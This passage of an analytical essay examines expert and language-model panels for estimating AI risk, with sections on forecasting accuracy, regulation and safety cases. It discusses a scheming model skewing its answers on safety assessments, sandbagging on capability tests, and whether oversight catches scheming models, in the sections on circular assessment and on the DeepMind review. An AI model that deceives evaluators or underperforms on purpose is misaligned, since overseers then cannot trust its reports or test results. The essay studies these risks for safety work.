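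The second round made the estimates worse. The mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. That expert, the only Opus panellist that had started from $550,000, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been an outlier. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

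Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask how much victims pay when they do pay. All ten panellists then gave starting estimates within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's medians stayed within 6% of the human medians at every level of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

Rerunning a human study to correct one question would have taken weeks, so faster reruns are an advantage of language-model panels. But disagreement with a human panel revealed the problem, and most future panels will have no human answers for comparison. Checking for mistakes only where models and people disagree also automatically raises measured agreement, because nobody examines the answers on which both are wrong. It would be better to ask each panellist to restate the question before the first round, and to check how the panellist behind any outlying answer interpreted the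 question before the mediator reports that answer.

### Ice sheets in 2050 and 2300

Lorenz and Fritz tested the method outside cybersecurity by using language models to repeat a 2019 study, in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The 2019 study came out before the models' training cutoff, so their training data may have included it, which should have made agreement with the experts easier.

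Lorenz and Fritz write that the panels followed the human medians in the near term and diverged over longer periods. But some near-term estimates matched poorly. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, while the human experts gave 120. For 2300, Opus 4.1's median was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's, a difference about as large as that between models and humans.

Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018 and ran the study again. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The measurements showed that the ice sheets had added about 0.4 millimetres more to sea level than the trend of 2000–2010 implied, but the margins of error were larger than this excess. A fall is reasonable if the panel had expected the melting to speed up sooner. It is less clear that a few years of data should lower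 a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right. Adding irrelevant measurements to the briefing would be a useful control, since a model may change its answer simply because the prompt contains new figures.

### Five personas, one set of beliefs

On the ransomware questions, panellists with different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while panellists with the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

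A persona doesn't change what a model has learned or how large an effect it tends to predict. In the first round, the Opus panel's average estimate of the number of crime groups was already more than six times GPT-5.1's. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the specialists in the Cybench pilot with five identical "superforecaster" personas, the averages moved by only two or three points.

Other evidence on personas is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes two small experiments by Metaculus in which combining personas brought little or no improvement, while several strong forecasting systems gained from combining models of different families. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which expert personas improved the models' output, but the models disagreed with one another and were biased towards subjects that are common in their training data. AI-assisted crime by small groups is presumably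 less common in that data than most subjects.

The small spread after discussion is the more dangerous result for a safety case. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the five experts' estimates were within about half a point of one another, but changing the model would move the answer by roughly nine times as much. An analyst who ran only that panel would not see this difference. When copies of a model discuss a question, they mainly learn where the majority stands. The Opus panellist with the $550,000 ransom is an example of what can result.

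People also move towards the group, but less than the models do. On the ransomware questions, the humans' relative spread fell by about a quarter between rounds, while the Opus panel's fell by about three-fifths. The GPT-5.1 panellists' answers hardly differed even in the first round. Lorenz and Fritz compare these results with survey research, in which models playing respondents match people's average answers but vary much less. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models.

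Two models can share an error. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave almost the same sea-level figure for 2050, about half the human figure, and on both models four in five panellists took the same reading of the ransom question. Developers train their models on much of the same text. Disagreement between models is therefore a stronger reason to distrust an estimate than agreement is to trust it.

### Forecasting as well as the best people

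On ordinary questions about future events, the best language-model systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

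Metaculus also runs a contest between its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, in which a tie scores zero. The bots were behind by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they were behind by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The summer gap is indistinguishable from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

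The same results are evidence against large panels. The ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. Weak members make an average worse, and their errors evidently didn't cancel out.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the parity claim, arguing that ForecastBench compares today's AI with superforecasters who answered in 2024, mostly worked alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the old baseline as a weakness. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, in which people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Together, the two results are strong evidence of rough parity between AI and human forecasters on ordinary questions.

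Another objection, which matters more for risk estimates, is that models may be copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, and Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the human superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. No market sets a price on the chance that a crime group writes working malware with a model's help, so a panel estimating that risk has no such price to copy or improve on.

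### Conditional questions about AI

Questions about uplift are also harder to forecast partly because they are conditional. They ask how likely attackers are to succeed if they have a certain model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A better test is in progress.

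Forecasting uplift also requires estimating how much the AI models themselves help. If the most skilled criminals get the best models, they will succeed more often than other groups even if the models don't help them. A forecaster who correctly predicts their success rate may still be wrong about the uplift. Researchers can't replay real events without the AI, so the institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and continue playing.

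Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI solved one. Forecasters don't necessarily underestimate uplift as well, since the human forecasters overestimated it when predicting the results of the laboratory and software trials.

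Good scores on ordinary questions also provide almost no evidence that a forecaster is accurate about very small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, this tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Superforecasters score around 0.08 on ForecastBench, so a forecaster could make this error on every rare event and stay near the top of the leaderboard.

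A track record also lets people correct a forecaster's habitual errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that adjusting bots' probabilities based on their past results improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. An analyst can't do this for uplift estimates without outcomes to compare them with, and a correction learned from forecasts of elections and share prices may not work for uplift estimates.

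Success on resolved questions shows that a current model can gather evidence and weigh it competently. There was no such assurance for the panel of GPT-4o-mini copies in the Arcadia Impact paper. This success is a good reason to let models do more of the work, but a much weaker reason to believe a particular figure. The closest thing to a proper test would be for a language-model panel to forecast the next laboratory uplift trial before anyone knows the result, as human forecasters did for Active Site's. The panel's estimates of uplift could then be compared with the trial's result.

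### A weekly estimate of catastrophe

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts, most of which will never undergo such a test. Four models search the web and estimate the chance of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The models don't discuss their answers, which avoids one cause of false agreement.

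The main forecast concerns an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The institute had asked human experts a similar question a few months earlier.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Four models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median, 6%, is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both of those must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 was far lower, near the human experts. The headline median doesn't show this split, but the dashboard shows each model's forecast separately.

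The models and the experts are not independent checks on each other. Each model chooses its own searches and could find the many human estimates of this risk on the web. If a model had read the experts' 2% estimate, an answer near 2% would only weakly confirm it. The four models also come from just two companies, two from each, so the panel has less variety than its size suggests.

The institute replaces the panel's models as better ones appear, so the forecast can change even when nothing else has. Running the old and new panels side by side for a few weeks would separate the effect of changing the models from the effect of events in the world.

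The dashboard also shows each model's forecast of how capable the best AI will be in six months, on an index compiled by Epoch AI. When the models assumed faster progress, at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Past performance is least reassuring for conditional forecasts about AI like this one. Forecasting Research Institute staff describe the outlook as a supplement to human judgment.

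### Models that judge their own kind

Using a panel of language models to estimate the danger of language models has a further problem, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". The panel's models have much the same design as the models they assess. If developers everywhere have overlooked some ability, models trained on what those developers write will probably overlook it too. More worryingly, a capable model might recognise a safety assessment and skew its answer, since a scheming model would have an obvious reason to call scheming unlikely.

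The GPT-4o-mini panel's 19% estimate for scheming was almost certainly not dishonest. Opus 5's low forecast doesn't suggest bad faith either, since human experts gave about the same figure. But when nobody knows the right answer, it isn't possible to tell an honest low estimate from a dishonest one by looking at it.

Some milder biases would be easy to check for. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both predicted the benchmark scores of agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the true scores are available, anyone with the individual predictions could check whether each model overrated its own developer's agents. For risk estimates, an analyst could give the panel the same description of a model's abilities twice, attributing the model once to the panel's own developer and once to a rival, and see whether the estimate changes.

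The benchmark panels lost most of their accuracy without model names, so a briefing that removes the names would have to replace each one with a detailed account of what the model can do. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining models with human experts and testing the estimates against outside data where they exist. Using models from several developers would also help, as long as they don't all share a source of error.

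## Whether elicited numbers should decide deployment

A panel's estimate could decide whether a developer releases a model, or be one piece of evidence among many. The EU, the UK AI Security Institute and several of the largest developers have set out how they would judge a model's safety, and none makes release depend on a panel's estimate.

### What officials and developers ask for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the EU's approach. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission published the final version in the summer of 2025. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

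Developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The code's examples of acceptable estimates include words such as "moderate" or "critical", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The code lists expert panels among eight possible ways to gather background information, alongside web searches and market analyses. A developer could therefore comply without using a panel or giving any probability as a number.

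Developers also don't have to say how likely their justification for a release is to be right. Instead, when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That ought to include a panel's track record. Experts have overestimated uplift in trials and underestimated how fast test scores would rise, so a developer that relied on a panel would have to explain how its margin allows for such errors. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing some of the defeaters in advance.

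For the main risks, including cyberattacks, the code's criteria for acceptable risk must include tiers of model capability. A developer may use risk estimates alongside these tiers but not instead of them.

The code could still in effect require something like a panel, because it calls for risk modelling and estimation that are "at least state-of-the-art". Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on what counts as state of the art. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* treats this as an opportunity for academics and civil society to raise the standard by improving the methods. But a method can become the state of the art simply because nobody has a better one. If EU officials decided that SaferAI's method was the state of the art, developers would have to match it, even though nobody has shown that its estimates are accurate.

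California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but Jackson and colleagues note that it largely does not define how to assess the risk.

In August 2024, the UK AI Security Institute said it expected the evidence in safety cases to include experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, failed attempts by a motivated team to break the safety measures, and information about the company and how it would use the model. The institute asked for neither expert panels nor numerical confidence. It acknowledged that researchers disagree strongly about severe risks and about which safety methods work, and it responded by publishing draft arguments for others to criticise. Two of its employees took part in the Cybench pilot but didn't represent the institute. The cyber template by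 Goemans and colleagues proposed probabilities only as a subject for later research.

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares several kinds of threshold in a report on cyber risk. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A risk threshold would address risk directly, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum also recommends consulting experts and running surveys, but to identify the worst scenarios.

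Capability thresholds still depend on judgment. Amazon's is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, one of Microsoft's is "meaningful uplift" for less skilled ones, and Anthropic's refers to the ability to "significantly enhance" attacks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must decide for themselves what such words mean. The Cybench pilot's panel thought that the models of early 2025 would raise a crime group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. It isn't clear whether that increase counts as material, meaningful or significant. A developer that says it doesn't count is also making an expert estimate, but without giving a number or recording who disagreed.

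### What numbers did for nuclear safety

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* uses the history of nuclear power to argue for quantifying risk. To calculate the risk of an accident, plant operators had to write down previously unstated assumptions, and reviewers could then challenge a particular data source or modelling choice. Regulators could also set a limit, which in the United States is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Even the much-criticised American study of 1975 produced new insights into what contributed most to the risk.

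Jackson and colleagues add that numbers let regulators compare AI with other dangers, find out which uncertainties matter most and judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose one safeguard would halve the number of criminals who can use a model and another would cut their success rate by a fifth. If damage is proportional to both, the first safeguard prevents half the damage and the second a fifth, whether the starting figure is $10 million or $100 million. Somebody still has to estimate the two reductions.

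Only some of these benefits carry over easily to AI. Stating assumptions is useful even if the final figure is badly wrong. In the Cybench pilot, for instance, panel members disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, and a developer can investigate that question. But enforcing a limit requires an estimate accurate enough to show which side of the limit a model is on.

Nuclear engineers have an advantage here because pumps and valves fail often enough for them to count the failures. They can also list most of the ways a reactor might fail. General-purpose AI has many more uses and users, and there are no comparable records of how often criminals succeed with its help.

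### Small panels and chosen experts

The small size of the panels is a problem. Five people gave final answers for the hardest task in the Cybench pilot, with an average of 58%. Even if they had been a random sample of cybersecurity experts who answered independently, the usual 95% confidence interval for the profession's average view would run from about 35% to 81%. This range is probably too narrow, because SaferAI invited the participants and they discussed their answers. It also covers only what experts believe, and they may be wrong.

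More detailed models don't necessarily help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. The number of pairs of factors that might be related also grows quickly, from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models treat factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection.

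The choice of experts matters even more if a developer makes it. A company that wanted a low estimate for the hardest Cybench task could have filled its panel with people who shared Group B's view and reported 38%. It wouldn't need to tell anyone what to answer, and each panellist could be honest and well qualified.

Language models make it easier to select a favourable estimate because reruns cost little. Suppose small changes in wording make a panel's estimate vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If a developer tries ten wordings and reports the lowest result, it will typically be nearly eight points below the average. The developer might not intend to mislead, since there is usually a plausible reason to prefer one wording to another. Publishing the question, the panel and the number of runs before the first answer would prevent much of this.

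Jackson and colleagues report support at the workshop for separating the roles. Some participants wanted developers to produce a basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it, and an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random. This would be an improvement, but the pool of evaluators is small. Steve Barrett, for example, led the Arcadia Impact paper, worked on SaferAI's cyber report and led the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case. This isn't improper, but it will be hard to find qualified reviewers who are unconnected.

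### Confidence on paper

Another objection is that a confidence figure may distract people from the argument it is supposed to summarise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York list assessing confidence among the characteristic features of a safety case, and the notation in their example includes markers for claims that need a statement of confidence. But they accept that the assessment can be qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI because it is so uncertain.

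Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases start too late. Developers train a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because the tests found no sufficiently serious problems. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", a term from the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

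A panel that meets a week before release could easily become part of a paper exercise. By then the developer has spent the money and announced the date, and a figure of 90% is easier to put in a summary than an unresolved argument about the tests. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives no evidence that figures make reviewers less careful, and safety cases written entirely in words can be paper exercises too. Timing probably matters more than format, because a panel that meets during development can identify a weak safeguard while there is still time to replace it.

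British safety law requires those responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, an estimate below some limit isn't enough to justify a release if the developer could cheaply add another safeguard. The developer would still need to estimate roughly how much the safeguard helps, but the comparison between safeguards would matter more than the absolute level of risk.

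### A review that looked for defeaters

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro tested confidence mainly by looking for reasons to doubt the argument. The reviewers, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used Assurance 2.0. They set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. They then checked the logic of every step, worked out how Gemini could cause severe harm, and wrote three structured arguments against the original case, called "counter-cases".

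DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight is enough to stop less skilled people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this argument with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the normal checks without anyone having to hide it.

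CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in its safety case, so the reviewers set their own minimum of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss was below that minimum. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about a model that causes harm on purpose, and someone might notice such a model's earlier attempts. Still, the examples show that a person under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, which DeepMind's argument had ruled out.

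A probability wouldn't have been as useful here. If a panel had given DeepMind's claim 80%, the developer would have known there was some doubt but not what to do about it. The CrowdStrike example points to a specific fix, such as tighter control over who or what can change important systems.

In another part of the case, DeepMind claimed that a model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and gave "expert consensus" as the evidence. It cited two works, which aren't enough to establish a consensus and which the reviewers thought supported only a weaker claim. A structured panel could have shown whether experts agreed and, if not, why.

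The main text of the review contains no numerical estimates of confidence. To weigh the evidence, two reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which can easily be expressed as a ratio. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails them 30% of the time. The ratio is about 3.2, so someone who started at 50% confidence that the ability is absent should move to 76%. But if the model may be sandbagging, a model with the ability might fail 70% of the time. The ratio would then be about 1.4, and confidence would rise only to 58%.

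Nobody knows whether 30% or 70% is closer to the truth, which helps explain why the reviewers preferred verbal grades. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles but that its results weren't directly useful. Even so, the invented numbers show the importance of sandbagging more clearly than a phrase like "weak confirmation" does.

The reviewers still see a use for confidence assessments. They recommend that anyone reviewing a safety case ask the developer how confident it is in its top claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, they should form their own judgment before asking, so that the developer's answer doesn't influence it.

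The search for defeaters also has no clear stopping point. A determined reviewer can always find another doubt about a new kind of technology, and a strict rule against unresolved doubts might block every model or encourage developers to call their doubts resolved. The reviewers would let a developer accept some remaining doubts after assessing and communicating the risk. DeepMind had named several defeaters and still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable, and using a panel is one way to do so openly.

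### Two ways to model the risk

The workshop paper, published in September 2026, compares two approaches to calculating AI risk. SaferAI's approach calculates the damage from particular attacks. The other comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which has the same first author, Krystal Jackson. This approach sets a limit on acceptable risk, then uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI-enabled attacks have crossed it. A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

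The network approach is better suited to a yes-or-no decision, and it can include defenders' measures as well as attackers' abilities. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Each added variable can also require many more expert estimates. The approach is less developed than SaferAI's, which already includes nine risk models. Its inventors presented it as a plausible path for other researchers to explore.

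Jackson and colleagues don't favor one approach, perhaps partly because people who worked on each helped write the paper. They recommend using several models together, as climate scientists do, and looking for conclusions that hold across them. For example, two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order. This seems sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence if both models get their inputs from the same few experts or the same language model.

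The paper also identifies a serious problem with using scenario models to approve releases. Such models cover only some of the ways people could misuse an AI system, so their totals tend to be too low. Suppose a regulator would tolerate $100 million a year in extra damage, and a developer's scenarios add up to $40 million. If those scenarios account for a third of the risk, the real figure is $120 million and the regulator should refuse approval. A total above the limit would be more informative, because adding the missing scenarios could only raise it. That assumes the estimates for the included scenarios are about right, which is also in doubt.

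Jackson and colleagues want research on whether superforecasters can replace or supplement domain experts in elicitation. People who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare, but it isn't clear that generalists can estimate uplift at a technical step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues also call for tests of simulated experts in different fields. They prioritize comparing language models over comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the choice of model affects estimates more than the persona does.

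Another priority is to try AutoElicit, a method in which a language model proposes the starting probabilities for a statistical model and human experts improve them by describing what they know in ordinary language. Its inventors tested it on tasks such as clinical classification, where the questions are much clearer than in AI risk. The priorities don't include weighting experts by their past accuracy, although it is one of the few ideas in this area supported by decades of evidence.

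Even a good panel may be a poor substitute for better tests. The paper describes elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests that don't measure the inputs a risk model requires. If so, some of the money for larger panels might be better spent on realistic attack exercises or uplift trials. Policymakers may also trust human experts more than equally accurate language models, which could be a reason to keep people on the panel.

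### What 272 experts can't say about one model

A much larger panel doesn't solve these problems if it answers a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 broad risks, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

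The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of this if governments and companies carried on as usual. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities 21.5%. They still put all 24 risks above 5% when they assumed practical safety measures were in place.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the combined risk depends on how much the 24 risks overlap. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, despite the safety measures. If they overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure. The categories overlap to some extent, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as misuse for weapons.

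The figures are also averages, which a few high answers can raise a lot, so a figure above 10% doesn't show that most of the panel thought a catastrophe was that likely. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages describe what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line.

These figures are compatible with the 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 that another group of experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute. In that question, a catastrophe meant the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Someone could consistently expect a $100 billion loss and think mass death extremely unlikely. Anyone who quotes either figure as "the experts' estimate of AI risk" should include the definition.

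The study can help governments decide which risks to work on first, and it records that the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it most responsible. It can't show whether a particular model is safe, because none of the 24 ratings refers to one model's test results, safeguards or users, and some of the risks, such as a race between developers, aren't specific to any one model. A developer couldn't use a low rating for cyberattacks to clear its own model for deployment, nor would a high rating show that the model was dangerous.

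### Letting an estimate prompt more work

An elicited number seems good enough to decide whether a developer should investigate further before a release. If an independently chosen panel gives a high estimate of uplift, the developer could be required to run a more realistic test, add a safeguard or limit access. A low estimate wouldn't count as permission to release. This treats the two errors differently because a false alarm wastes time and money, while false reassurance could lead to an attack.

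False alarms would still add up. If five panels each had a 20% chance of wrongly raising an alarm, and any one of them could delay a release, about two in three safe models would be delayed. Developers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The rule would need a fixed number of panels and a threshold set in advance. Jackson and colleagues expect such thresholds to require simpler models that are easier to repeat.

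More evidence may also take too long to collect. The laboratory sessions in Active Site's trial ran for about eight weeks, and many companies would be reluctant to hold back a model even for that long because of one panel's estimate. A staged release is a reasonable compromise, and the EU's code lists it as a possible safety measure. The developer first gives access to vetted users, watches what they do with the model and widens access gradually. It can withdraw the model if the panel's fears prove justified. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so releasing a model for download should require much stronger evidence than a panel's reassuring estimate.
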